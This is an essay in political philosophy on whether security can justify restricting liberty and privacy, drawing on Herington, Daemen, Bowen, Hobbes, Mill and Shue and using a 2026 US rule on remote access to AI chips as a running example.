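# Whether Security Justifies Restrictions on Liberty and Privacy

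## What security, liberty and privacy mean, and how the argument runs

Governments often restrict what people may do, or collect information about them, in the name of security. Airport staff search bags, banks ask new customers for identity papers, and intelligence agencies keep records of phone calls. As Waldron notes in *Safety and Security*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought security was the whole point of having a state. Political philosophers have argued ever since about how much security entitles a state to do. Part of the dispute is factual and concerns whether a given measure works. The rest is about values, especially what sort of good security is and how much it should count against liberty and privacy.

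A recent case is a rule that the US Department of Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 about data centres outside the United States that rent out the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Suppliers now need a government licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. To show that they had no such knowledge, suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead, as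 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The department says its purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using this computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). According to VOA, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security".

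If officials had said only that the rule would keep chips out of the reach of Chinese companies, they would have described the restriction without giving a reason for it. By appealing to security, the department gives a reason, or at least promises one: without the rule, somebody is more likely to lose something that matters. But the word can also persuade people before anyone has said who would lose what. Daemen (2024), in *Just to be sure*, draws on research into "securitisation", which suggests that the public tends to accept extraordinary measures once it sees an issue as a matter of security. Herington (2015), in *Philosophy*, complains that people often have to guess what a speaker means by "security".

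### Security

People have security *from* something, such as illness or attack, and security *of* something, such as a job or a home. One useful definition, from Daemen's *Freedom, security, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), combines the two in a relation between a person, a risk and a good, where the person is secure against the risk in her enjoyment of the good. Daemen models this on the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's 1967 analysis of freedom as a relation between an agent, a constraint she is free from, and something she is free to do or become. Daemen sets no limit on what may count as a risk or a good, and she accepts that speakers often leave one or both unsaid. Leaving them unsaid did little harm in the pandemic, since everybody knew that the good was bodily health and the risk was infection.

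The blanks are harder to fill for the chip rule. The risk may be that a foreign army will use rented chips to design better weapons, and the good may be the lives of the people those weapons might kill. But Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes the wider policy of restricting chip sales as an attempt to stay ahead of China in a contest for predominance in AI. If the good is predominance, we need a further argument to show that it makes any particular person's life or health safer.

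That further argument matters because Daemen stipulates that the one who is secure or insecure is an individual human being. She argues that public decisions should ultimately count the security of individuals, "not that of the state or some other collective entity". On this view, national security, meaning the safety of a state's territory, institutions and power, matters for what it does for people. It often does a great deal, since a state that cannot repel an invasion cannot protect anyone's home. But national and individual security can also conflict. A secret police force may make a government very safe and its citizens much less so. Daemen cites Waldron and the political theorist Glen Newey for the point that civil liberties themselves give people security against the state.

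The word "security" is ambiguous in a second way. *The Concept of Security*, a chapter on infectious disease emergencies, distinguishes security as a state of being from security as a practice. Guards, scanners and identity checks are security practices, but they may not make anyone more secure. Anyone judging whether these practices are worth having needs to know whether they do.

The state of being secure comes in degrees. In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, Herington (2019) defines a person's security with respect to some good as, roughly, her probability of enjoying at least a given amount of it. The good may be all-or-nothing, like sufficient clean water, or a level on a scale, like an annual income of $20,000. The probability may concern a moment or a stretch of time, and the two can differ greatly. A person who is nearly certain to have clean water tomorrow may have a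 poor chance of having it every day for twenty years.

Herington distinguishes three senses of security. *Fact-relative security* is the objective probability that a person will enjoy the good, given the state of the world at the time and regardless of what she believes. *Belief-relative security* is the probability that she herself assigns to enjoying it. Herington thinks the distinction between these two holds whether "objective probability" means a long-run frequency or the confidence that an ideally informed observer would have. The *feeling of security* is a state of calm assurance, not a belief.

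His main example shows that a person's fact-relative and belief-relative security can differ. Three women, Ava, Bao and Carol, have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday. Ava and Bao have a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing them in any given year. Ava learns of hers, but Bao's laboratory mixes up the results and tells her that she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. The chance of surviving the defect for ten years is 0.7¹⁰, or a little under 3 per cent, yet all three women live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at forty. During that decade Ava had neither kind of security of her life, while Bao had almost no fact-relative security but about as much belief-relative security as Carol.

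The feeling can float free of both. Herington mentions the undocumented migrant on anti-anxiety medication, who feels calm while believing, correctly, that she could lose her job and home. Someone with an anxiety disorder may have the reverse problem. (Herington's own verdict is that the belief and the feeling can contribute directly to a person's well-being and the bare fact cannot.)

These cases have counterparts in policy. A visible patrol may calm a neighbourhood without preventing any burglaries, and a secret wiretap may prevent an attack without making anyone feel safer. Daemen's later work combines the elements in a more demanding notion, "security as sureness", on which a person is secure in a good only if she will in fact enjoy it, believes that she will, and does not fear that she won't. This notion has some appeal as an ideal, but keeping the elements separate is more useful for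 judging a measure, because officials can easily deliver one and take credit for another.

### Liberty and privacy

Philosophers mostly use "liberty" and "freedom" interchangeably, and they disagree about what both words mean. Daemen sets out four understandings, and applying them to a single case shows how they differ. Suppose a doctoral student wants to rent a large cluster (a group of chips working together on one job), and the law requires her cloud company to check her identity and turn her away if it is in doubt.

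On the first understanding, freedom is non-interference. Hobbes described freedom as the absence of external impediments to motion, and in the twentieth century Isaiah Berlin limited those impediments to interference by other people. Later writers in this tradition add that a person can be unfree even if no interference occurs. If a door would lock the moment a man tried to leave, he is not free to leave, even if he never tries. Likewise, the student has lost an option if the company would refuse her, whether or not she applies.

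Liberals such as John Stuart Mill want the law to mark out areas in which people should in principle be free from interference. Many constitutions now do this with a list of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, speech and association. None of these lists includes renting chips, so on this view the law takes away little of the student's liberty unless it also affects what she may publish or whom she may work with.

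Philosophical republicans such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner think a person is free to the extent that nobody has arbitrary power over her. Pettit calls being subject to such power "domination". If the student gets her cluster but an official could cut her off tomorrow without giving reasons, she is dominated, even if the official is kind and never does it.

Amartya Sen and other capability theorists define freedom as a person's actual opportunities to achieve well-being, so poverty and illness reduce freedom, as other people can. If the student could never have afforded the cluster, she lacked this freedom before the law came in.

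Daemen keeps all four, treating each as describing one part of what people value as freedom. That seems right for judging restrictions, because a narrow definition makes it easy to understate what people lose. For example, a defender of the imaginary law who counts only basic liberties could say that the student has lost almost nothing.

Privacy is, if anything, a more contested idea. Himma (2007), in *Privacy Versus Security*, notes that some authors doubt whether the interests called privacy have anything in common. He considers only informational privacy, and describes a moral right to it. Where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, this right obliges others not to try to get certain kinds of information about her without her consent or some other legitimate authority. Informational privacy also covers spreading the information, since, as Himma notes, people can wrong someone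 by publishing certain private facts about her even when the facts are true. He leaves out choices about contraception and abortion, which American courts have protected as a matter of privacy, because he thinks they are better understood as liberties.

Privacy in this sense is distinct from liberty. A curfew takes away liberty without revealing anything about anyone. If the cloud company copies the student's passport, asks what she is working on and then rents her the cluster anyway, she has less privacy but the same options as before. She may also have less liberty in the republican sense, if the file gives somebody power over her that no rule controls.

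### Kinds of value

Defenders of security often call it a fundamental value, which could mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the usual account of *intrinsic value* as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Happiness is the standard example, because it makes sense to want it without wanting anything further from it. A bus ticket has *instrumental value* because it is a means of getting somewhere, and a lift from a friend would do just as well.

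Sleep does not fit either description well. Few people would want a life of nothing but sleep, so it is hard to believe that sleep is what makes life good. But unlike the bus ticket, sleep has no substitute, and without it a person can do very little that is worth doing. Something that is an irreplaceable precondition of other goods has *enabling value*.

A spare copy of a family's photographs adds no new pictures, and the family could enjoy the originals without it. The copy is valuable because it protects their enjoyment of something else they value, so if the pictures were worthless, the copy would be too. One can call this protective kind of value a *meta-value*.

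A high probability of enjoying some good may also be welcome only as a sign, much as a good medical test result is. Daemen discusses the example of a test that shows a patient to be in good health. The result is welcome only as a sign because the test did not make the patient healthy.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the appeal to security becomes an argument that one can check a step at a time.

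1. Security has a certain status as a value: it is intrinsically good, for instance, or it has enabling value.
2. That status gives security priority over liberty and privacy, or at least great weight against them.
3. This measure increases security.
4. No less costly measure would do.
5. The gain in security is worth the loss of liberty and privacy.

Therefore the government may rightly impose the measure.

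The argument works only if "security" means the same thing in every step. Someone might support step 1 by pointing to the misery of people who live in fear, and then support step 3 with evidence that the measure strengthens the state. Both claims could be true and the conclusion would still not follow, because neither shows that strengthening the state makes people feel less afraid.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. The pleasure of a warm bath is good for its own sake and a vaccination is good only as a means, yet nobody would skip the vaccination for the bath. How much remains to be shown after step 2 depends on which version of it a person accepts. Under what philosophers call *lexical priority*, no amount of a lower value can outweigh any loss of a higher one. If security had lexical priority over privacy, step 5 would follow from step 3, since any gain in security, however slight,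 would outweigh any loss of privacy. If security merely has great weight, we still need to know how large the gain and the loss are.

A person who accepts the first two steps may still have to reject a particular measure at the third. Himma, for example, believes that security takes precedence over privacy when the two really conflict, but he objects to the provision of the USA PATRIOT Act, the American counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks of September 2001, that let police inspect library records. He suspects that terrorists are much too careful to do their research with public library books. If so, the inspections make nobody safer, security and privacy do not conflict in this case, and his general principle does not justify the inspections. Himma does not try to prove his suspicion, but the logic holds whether or not it is correct.

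Daemen gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a freedom reduces security only if people are inclined to use it and using it damages, or risks damaging, some good. Removing a freedom that fails either condition reduces liberty without improving security.

The American chip rule also meets its first real difficulty here. The department's aim, as quoted by Tang, is to stop anyone getting round "existing restrictions on access to sensitive American technology" by renting chips in third countries. Tang gives evidence of such a gap, reporting that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed was supplying Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. But closing a gap in a restriction increases security only if the restriction itself does, so the case for the new rule can be no stronger at step 3 than the case for the existing restrictions.

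Step 4 is to check whether a narrower measure would have worked. The department narrowed the rule in one respect by exempting systems that online retailers and social media companies use. It said that these do not pose the same national security threat, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The exemption is sensible. It also commits the department to the claim that risk depends on what a customer does with the chips as well as where the customer comes from, and outsiders can examine that claim.

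Step 5 requires *proportionality*, meaning that what a measure protects must be worth what it takes away. The comparison is awkward here because the gains and losses fall on different people. Customers of foreign data centres must disclose their ownership or do without the chips, while the department is mainly concerned with the security of Americans.

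## Whether security is good for its own sake

Arguments for giving security priority often begin with the claim that it is good for its own sake. Himma, for example, holds that people value it intrinsically. Herington offers a good test of this claim by asking which of three women who had heart scans had the worst life. Ava knew she had a heart defect, Bao had the same defect without knowing it, and Carol was healthy. Their lives were outwardly identical until a car accident at forty.

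Most people will say that Ava's decade was worse than Carol's, because she spent it expecting to die. Bao's case is harder. If her decade was as good as Carol's, her objective chance of survival made no difference to how well her life went. If it was worse, a risk that never materialised, and that nobody knew about, still harmed her somewhat.

The traditional view is that exposing someone to a risk of harm does not in itself harm her. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe calls the opposing claim, that imposing such a risk can itself be harmful, the "Risk Harm Thesis". Its supporters include Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her.

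Herington avoids examples like this one because Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, and our disapproval of her may colour our judgement of how Adam's life went. He uses a heart defect instead, which wrongs nobody. He also compares the lives after they have ended. Everyone agrees that Carol had the best prospects at thirty, but they can still disagree about whether her life turned out any better than Bao's.

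Herington calls something "basically good" for a person if it is part of what makes her life go well, or if she needs it to enjoy one of those parts. Something that meets only the second condition has enabling value but not intrinsic value, so a thing can be basically good without being good for its own sake. Whether any kind of security qualifies depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have several rival theories about that.

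### Felt calm

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains happiness and not suffering, so nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experience. On this theory, the feeling of security can be good for its own sake. Epicurus thought happiness had two components, freedom from bodily pain and *ataraxia*, the calm of someone who has what she needs and no reason to fear the future. Cicero called this calm the "object of supreme desire". Jeremy Bentham thought the "pain of anticipation" was a distinct evil that could be as bad as the loss a person dreads. He argued that protecting a man from actual loss is not enough, because human beings, unlike animals, do not live only in the present (quoted in Daemen 2022, *Being Sure and Living Well*).

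For a hedonist, then, Ava had the worst life of the three, and Bao's was as good as Carol's because the state of Bao's heart never affected her experience.

People pay to be frightened by horror films and roller coasters, which raises a doubt about the value of calm. Herington replies that this fear is shallow and brief, and that people enjoy it while they are otherwise safe. People who live with lasting threats to their basic needs do not describe the experience as exhilarating.

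A more serious doubt is that someone who fears a real danger seems better off than someone who walks into it with a false sense of security. Herington answers that calm can make a person's life better today even if it makes her life worse next year. He adds that accurate beliefs help people avoid danger, and that people act on them better when they are calm. Daemen is less sure that calm helps. A man about to be robbed of his wallet may run faster or shout louder if he is already afraid. But that only shows that fear can be useful, which a hedonist can accept.

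Daemen also questions whether security has a feeling of its own. Herington gives the example of a lost toddler who feels calm when she finds her parents again, but Daemen thinks this feeling is better described as relief. She prefers to define the emotional side of security as the absence of fear, which supports other good things, such as sleep and concentration, but isn't itself a source of pleasure. On this account, Ava's fear spoiled her decade, but Carol's lack of fear gave her no extra pleasure. That seems closer to ordinary life than Epicurus's view. It also weakens the claim that feeling secure is good for its own sake, since fear may be what is bad in itself.

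### Wanting to be safe

Many philosophers reject hedonism because it implies that a person who merely thinks she has friends is as well off as one who has them. A popular alternative is that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Finkelstein uses this idea to argue that bare risk is harmful. People prefer a lower chance of harm to a higher one, so exposing them to risk frustrates that preference. Herington admits there is some evidence that people have this preference, since few regret buying insurance they never claimed on. Zhou, in *Harm and risks of harm*, likewise argues that, on a desire-based account of well-being, exposure to an unwanted risk is itself a harm. If this is right, Bao was worse off than Carol because Bao wanted to be safe and was not.

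Herington thinks the argument faces a dilemma about whether to count a person's actual desires or those she would have if she were fully informed and rational.

Suppose the desires that count are the ones people actually have. A man reaches for a glass that he thinks holds a delicious chardonnay, but it holds an awful sherry. He gets the glass he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this was good for him. A subway passenger hopes that a good-looking stranger finds him attractive. She does, but neither shows any interest, and they get off at different stops. He got what he wanted without knowing it, and Herington cannot see that it did him any good. Bao's case is the reverse, because she failed to get something she wanted and never found out. One could amend the theory to count a desire only when the person believes it has come true. But then the belief in safety would explain the benefit,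 and Bao had that belief.

Suppose instead that the desires that matter are those of a fully informed person. A fully informed Bao would know about her heart defect and that it was never going to hurt her, so she would have no obvious reason to mind it.

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, shows that Finkelstein can escape this dilemma. Suppose someone wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that she has developed an allergy to it that causes a reaction half the time. We can ask what she would want if she knew about the allergy and the odds, but not whether this slice would cause a reaction. She would still face a risk and could still want to avoid it. Bowen also defends the appeal to actual desires, arguing that satisfying a confused desire may be good for someone in one respect but bad for her overall.

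Bowen defends the argument against this objection but then raises another, which I think is more damaging. Some desires are derived, meaning that people want one thing only because they want another. Dan, for example, wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Or suppose two people each want an apple. One can reach it from the ground, while the other needs a ladder, wants one, and finds one nearby. If satisfying derived desires made people better off, the person with the ladder would benefit more, having satisfied two desires instead of one, which is absurd.

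The desire not to be at risk of harm looks like Dan's desire for snow, because people want to avoid the risk in order to avoid the harm. Bowen tests this by imagining a woman, Bloggs, who does not mind whether she suffers a particular harm, because compensation would make up for it and for any anxiety. If Bloggs still objected to the *risk* of that harm, her objection would seem very strange.

Bowen still allows that someone might want safety for its own sake. On a desire theory, security would have some direct value for that person. But a complete set of Belgian stamps would have the same kind of value for someone who wanted one, and people who call security a fundamental value mean more than that.

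### Goods that depend on what would have happened

Other theorists hold that certain things are good for people whatever they feel or want. Their lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Security might also belong on these lists, given the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on what Herington calls "modally robust" goods. A person has such a good only if some condition would hold in a range of other circumstances as well as the actual ones.

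Friendship is the clearest example. A friend cares about you and would still care if you were poor. Someone who would drop you if you lost your money is not your friend, even if you never lose it. So facts about what *would* happen can affect how good a person's life is now. This seems to be what a defender of fact-relative security needs. Bao had people who loved her, but in most of her possible futures she would not have lived to enjoy their care.

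Herington replies that robustness and security are different properties. The robustness of a friend's care depends on whether she would care about you now if your circumstances were different. Its security depends on how likely you are to keep it, as things actually are. A very rich man may have a companion who cares about him only for his wealth. If he is unlikely ever to lose the money, her care is secure but not robust. Care can also be robust but not secure. A devoted friend who is dying would care about you whether you were rich or poor, but you are unlikely to have her care for much longer.

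Pettit's list of such goods is also short. It includes love, respect and honesty, which mostly require protection from changes in other people's attitudes. Love requires that someone would still care for you if her feelings about you changed, but it does not require you to have a healthy heart. Bao's relationships were therefore as real as Carol's.

Herington allows a limited exception. Protection against other people's arbitrary will may be directly good for a person, because it is part of having a relationship of respect with them. But this protection is close to what republicans mean by freedom from domination, and a security agency with unchecked powers threatens it just as a violent neighbour does.

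### Planning

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, asks whether people at risk of not meeting their physical needs in the future are worse off *now*. He explains the value of security by what creatures with limited knowledge and limited powers need in order to act at all, and denies that "freedom from fear" explains it. Herington sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. A person who cannot make reasonable plans is worse off for it.
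2. She cannot make reasonable plans unless she can reasonably take it for granted that she will go on meeting her vital needs, meaning whatever her body needs to function normally.
3. She cannot reasonably take this for granted if those needs are in fact insecure.

Therefore a person whose vital needs are in fact insecure is worse off, whatever she believes.

The argument relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. A plan commits a person to an end but leaves many of the steps to be decided later. If a lecturer plans to mark exams this afternoon, she need not decide yet which pen to use, but she must suppose that she will be able to collect the scripts from her office. For Bratman, that supposition is part of what makes her plan rational. John adds that a plan is *reasonable* only if the planner's suppositions are likely to be true. Anyone who makes a plan supposes that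 they will live long enough to carry it out. If Bao spent her thirties planning for retirement, her plan was rational but not reasonable in John's sense.

The claims about vital needs are hard to dispute, given what John means by "reasonable". But Herington disputes the claim that losing the capacity for *reasonable* planning in itself makes a person worse off. He introduces a fourth woman, Dina, who believes that she has Ava's defect although her heart is healthy and she has plenty of evidence that it is. Ava and Dina both make only the shortest plans. Both have happy moments, achieve very little and die at the same age. John's argument implies that Dina was better off, because the facts would have supported longer plans. But she never made any, and it is hard to see how the unused possibility benefited her.

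True suppositions help people succeed, but the dispute is over what else is good about planning. Herington considers three answers. Planning may help a person understand her own actions. It may be part of achieving something rather than merely getting it. Building a business that earns $1 million is an achievement, for example, while inheriting $1 million is not. Or planning may unite the earlier and later parts of a life into the life of a single agent. Bao could have had all of these. If she planned a business at thirty and built it by thirty-eight, the state of her heart did not make it any less of an achievement. She needed to believe that she would be around to do it, so Herington concludes that belief-relative security is basically good and fact-relative security is not.

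Daemen doubts even the part about belief, because plans can be conditional. Someone who says "if I find a caring partner, I am going to start a family" has a rational plan even if she doesn't believe that she will find one, as long as she doesn't believe that she won't. Likewise, Daemen says, a person with a bad heart can plan for the future unless she believes that she will definitely die.

This is right only up to a point, as Ava's case shows. Her chance of living another year is 70 per cent, so she can book a holiday for next summer. But her chance of living two more years is 49 per cent, and of living five more about 17 per cent. A sensible person in her position would believe that she will not be alive in ten years. So long projects do require some confidence in survival, though far less than certainty. That confidence is valuable because it enables people to achieve things, and the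 achievement is what is good for its own sake.

Daemen's own account is that confidence is useful because it saves people money, time and effort. A person who fears attack on the street may pay for taxis everywhere, or stay at home and miss a great deal (an example she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's work on disadvantage). A person who is sure of a job in another part of the country can start looking for a home there early. People get the full benefit only when their confidence is justified. Someone so sure of her health that she buys no insurance saves on premiums, but she has no cover if she falls ill.

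Oberdiek makes another attempt to connect bare risk with human agency, comparing the imposition of a risk to laying a trap on somebody's path. Even if she never steps in it, she has lost the option of walking there safely. If having a good range of options is part of autonomy, and autonomy is part of well-being, then risks that people never notice can make their lives worse. Bowen objects that on some accounts a choice is autonomous because of how the person made it, whatever other options she had. He also points out that babies and people with advanced dementia are not autonomous, yet exposing them to danger matters just as much. This suggests that lost options are not the general reason why risk matters, though it does not prove that hidden risks leave an adult's autonomy intact.

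### The isolation test

Intrinsic value can also be tested more directly, without relying on any particular theory of well-being. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century English philosopher, proposed what is now called the method of isolation. We imagine that a thing exists entirely by itself, without its usual causes, effects and accompaniments, and ask whether its existence would still be good. Daemen applies this test to security in her dissertation and concludes that security is not an intrinsic value, but that it "can be valuable for the sake of other key values", among them well-being, freedom and equality. In an interview for Leiden University's *Just to be sure... At any cost?* (2024), she said she hoped that people would stop regarding security as an end in itself.

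An example makes the verdict plausible. Suppose that on Monday a sick woman has a 99 per cent chance of getting a hospital bed on Friday. She has no idea that her chance is so good, so it neither cheers her up nor changes what she does. On Friday, by bad luck, the bed goes to someone else. She had nearly perfect fact-relative security of a hospital bed on Monday, but it does not seem to have made anything about Monday good, whereas an hour of pleasure that day would have been worth having whatever happened on Friday.

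Moore supplied a possible reply, since he thought that a whole could have more value than its parts have separately. A defender of security can therefore concede that security is worthless without the good it secures, but insist that enjoying a good *securely* is better than just enjoying it. This is the most natural reading of the view that security is intrinsically valuable, and the isolation test cannot rule it out. To assess it, we have to return to Carol and Bao and compare a secure life with an insecure one that has all the same things in it.

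### Choosing between Carol's life and Bao's

If people could pick one of these two lives, most would surely pick Carol's. Herington grants that many would do so even if they knew both lives would feel exactly the same from the inside, and that this intuition is hard to shake. Defenders of security's intrinsic value can fairly say that if none of the usual theories of well-being explains the preference, those theories may be incomplete.

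The first case is a person who must choose between the two lives at thirty, without knowing about the accident. Bao's life offers just under an even chance of reaching thirty-two, while Carol's offers a good chance of reaching eighty. Anyone who wants to live should choose Carol's, but wanting to live fully explains that choice. The choice therefore shows only that fact-relative security is well worth having as a means to more life, which nobody in this debate denies.

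Now suppose the outcome is fixed, so that you will have the same ten years and die in the same car whichever life you choose. If ten years of fact-relative security were an important good in itself, having Carol's heart should be worth some sacrifice, perhaps a year of life or a few good friendships. I doubt many people would give up even a pleasant weekend for it. If that is right, the preference for Carol's life loses most of its strength once the outcome is known.

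Some of it may survive, but we can explain what remains in two ways without supposing that security is intrinsically good. First, people almost never know how a risk will turn out when they choose, so avoiding danger is a sound habit, and it may persist when a philosopher tells them to ignore the danger. Second, the accident took more from Carol, who lost several decades, whereas Bao would more likely than not have died within two years anyway. People can easily mistake this difference between their deaths for a difference between the lives they had led.

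In her work on flourishing, Daemen finds it plausible that a person who correctly believes she will stay healthy is better off than one who falsely believes it, even if neither ever acts on the belief. Carol would then be better off than Bao, who was wrong about her heart. But Ava would also be better off than Dina in one respect, since Ava was right about hers. The value would therefore lie in not being deceived, whether the news is good or bad.

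None of this proves that the preference is a mistake, and a defender can still insist that it needs no further justification. But nobody would give up much for security for its own sake once they knew the outcome, so it is a weak reason to override other values.

A risk can matter even if it never comes true. In Bowen's main example, a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and the housemate sleeps on. Bowen argues that the act did not harm the housemate, or at least that harm is not what makes it significant. But the act is clearly significant, and nobody would deny that the housemate has a complaint. By the same reasoning, a government that lets a factory expose thousands of people to a hidden danger deserves some blame, even if by luck none of them falls ill.

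### When insecurity is good for people

Daemen also argues that a flourishing life needs some insecurity. As a student she lived with twelve other people, and she cannot imagine a better way to have lived at the time. Being bound to live there after graduating would have been bad for her, though having the option to stay would have done no harm. Knowing that a good thing is coming can also spoil it. News of a first job would mean less to someone who had been certain of it for months, and some of the best things in life are ones that people never thought to expect. Even fear can be enjoyable, as in the moment before telling someone that you love them. A person who never faces difficulty also has little chance to develop resilience or achieve much.

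These points show that more security is not always better, even when nothing has to be given up to get it. Taken alone, they do not show that security lacks intrinsic value. Pleasure may be good for its own sake, even though a person can have so much of it that she gets nothing else done.

However, the examples are mostly about homes, jobs and romance, and uncertainty about whether a bomb will go off doesn't make anyone's life richer. Daemen wants the surprises to rest on a "solid foundation of security". She also warns against moving too quickly from her account to politics, because a liberal state is supposed to let citizens decide what a good life is. That caution applies equally to officials who want to toughen people up and to those who want to protect them from everything.

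### Reassurance and fear in public policy

If fact-relative security is good only as a means, that is no reason for governments to care less about it. Governments make policy before anyone knows the outcome. When a health ministry buys vaccines, it cannot tell who would otherwise have died, so it can protect people only by improving their chances.

Whether security is good for its own sake does affect the reason a government can give for a measure. *Health Security and Risk Aversion* treats health security as an aversion to risky policy options, and one possible ground it explores for this aversion is that security is intrinsically valuable. Suppose that 10,000 people have a deadly disease. A cautious treatment programme is sure to save 1,000 of them. A riskier one has an even chance of saving 2,200 or nobody, so on average it saves 1,100. If nobody can tell in advance which patients will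 benefit, each patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival under the cautious programme and an 11 per cent chance under the riskier one. Choosing the cautious programme therefore makes every patient slightly less secure, so the intrinsic value of each patient's security cannot be the reason to choose it. There may be other good reasons, and the paper also considers that a society needs security in order to plan and that caution is a fitting response to very limited information.

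It also follows that reassurance has some value even without protection. A patrol that prevents no burglaries may still benefit an elderly man by letting him sleep. In the extreme case, Bao's laboratory made a mistake that gave her a better decade than Ava had, but only because Ava, in Herington's story, did nothing useful with the truth. If an operation could have repaired the defect, the same mistake would have denied Bao the chance to have it. False reassurance is harmless only when people can do nothing useful about the danger, which is seldom true of crime or disease. Residents who trust a useless patrol may stop locking their doors. They may also object when they find out that the city has been spending their money on a patrol that only makes them feel safer.

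Where the public is more frightened than the facts warrant, one alternative, which Daemen mentions, is to bring people's perception of the risk into line with the real risk. This calms them without deceiving them or restricting their liberty.

Measures that raise fear have a downside for the same reason. Suppose that posters warning of terrorism give each of a million rail passengers one minute of unease a day, which adds up to nearly two years of unease every day. The posters may still be justified, since the unease is mild, an attack would be terrible, and a warning could lead somebody to report a bomb. But an official who counts only the attacks prevented overlooks the unease, which is itself a loss of the security that the posters were meant to provide.

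While a programme is secret, it cannot reassure or frighten anyone, so its value as a security measure must come entirely from the harm it prevents.

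## Security as a value that protects other values

A secret programme that prevents a murder is worth having because of the life it saves. Someone who doubts that security is good for its own sake can still think it matters enormously, since most of what people value is easy to lose. Philosophers who praise security have mostly done so because it protects other things of value.

### Hobbes, Bentham and Mill

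In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described how people would live with no government to stop them from attacking one another. He thought that nobody would farm, build or trade overseas, because nobody could count on keeping what they produced. There would be no arts, letters or society either. Hobbes considered the constant fear and danger of violent death the worst part, but much of his list consists of goods that people would never create. A farmer who expects raiders at harvest time does not plant, so he has no crop even if the raiders never come.

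Hobbes usually defined his terms with care, yet he wrote little about what security is. Waldron suggests in *Safety and Security* that this is because Hobbes always had in mind the security *of* something, such as life and limb or the chance to live out one's natural span. Hobbes also told rulers that their subjects' safety meant "a happy life so far as that is possible", not mere survival.

Bentham called "the care of security" the principal object of law, a phrase Waldron quotes. He was thinking mainly of property. People who can count on keeping what they have can form "a general plan of conduct", which joins the separate moments of their lives into a whole. When insecurity gets bad enough, people are too busy guarding what they still have to enjoy it. Bentham thought only law could create this expectation. If so, bad law can also destroy it. A government that seizes land without warning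 makes every landowner insecure in Bentham's sense, including those whose land it leaves alone.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill called security "the most vital of all interests" and ranked only food as a greater necessity. He argued that people need different benefits and can replace or go without many of them, but nobody can do without security. If anyone stronger could take everything from us a moment from now, he reasoned, only the pleasure of the present moment would be worth anything to us.

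Mill exaggerates a little. In August 1942, musicians weakened by hunger performed Shostakovich's Seventh Symphony in Leningrad while the German army besieged the city. The concert was surely worth something to the people who heard it, although none of them could count on being alive a month later. But it took an enormous effort, and most of ordinary life in the city had stopped. A more defensible claim is that insecurity destroys much of what people value and makes the rest far harder to get.

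### Shue's argument

The American philosopher Henry Shue turned this kind of observation into an argument about rights in *Basic Rights* (1980). He wanted to show that people have a right to subsistence, which includes adequate food and unpolluted water, and he began with physical security because most people already accept a right to it. The chapter *Security and Subsistence* describes the right to physical security as a right against murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault.

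In *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, Tomalty sets out Shue's reasoning about subsistence in steps. Applied to physical security, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a right to something, such as freedom of assembly.
2. If everyone has a right to one thing, and can enjoy it only by enjoying another, then everyone has a right to the other thing too.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without physical security.

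Therefore everyone has a right to physical security.

In Shue's special sense of the word, a person "enjoys" a right only if social arrangements protect him. A man whom anyone could attack, and who has escaped attack only by luck, does not enjoy his right against assault. Since no society can protect people from everything, Shue asks only for a reasonable guarantee against "standard threats", which are "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable". These include muggings but not meteorites.

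A credible threat of violence can stop someone from exercising any right. Suppose the law allows the people of a town to hold public meetings, but a gang threatens to beat anyone who attends. The townspeople still have a legal right of assembly, but they cannot use it. The gang could do the same to people who vote, worship or go to court.

Shue claims that hungry people are too weak to exercise their rights. Tomalty reports an objection from the philosopher Simon Caney that some rights, such as equality before the law, require no strength. But Shue also argues that people who lack subsistence are vulnerable to coercion, and this applies at least as well to people who lack physical security. A witness may withdraw her evidence out of fear, or a plaintiff may drop his case, and then neither benefits from the equal treatment the courts would have given them.

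Kiper (2011), in *Henry Shue on Basic Rights*, notes that Shue's argument is conditional. Shue doesn't have to prove that rights exist, only that if people have any rights, they have a right to security. Someone who rejects the idea of rights can therefore ignore the argument, but a civil libertarian who complains that a search violated her right to privacy cannot, because she has already accepted that people have rights.

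*Wrong about Rights*, a review in Reason, objects that Shue defines a right as requiring others to provide people with the enjoyment of it. If a right to speak were only a claim that nobody silence me, I would have that right in full even without a police force. This is a fair point about the word "right", but people who campaign for free speech want to be able to speak, and the right isn't much use to them if a gang can stop them.

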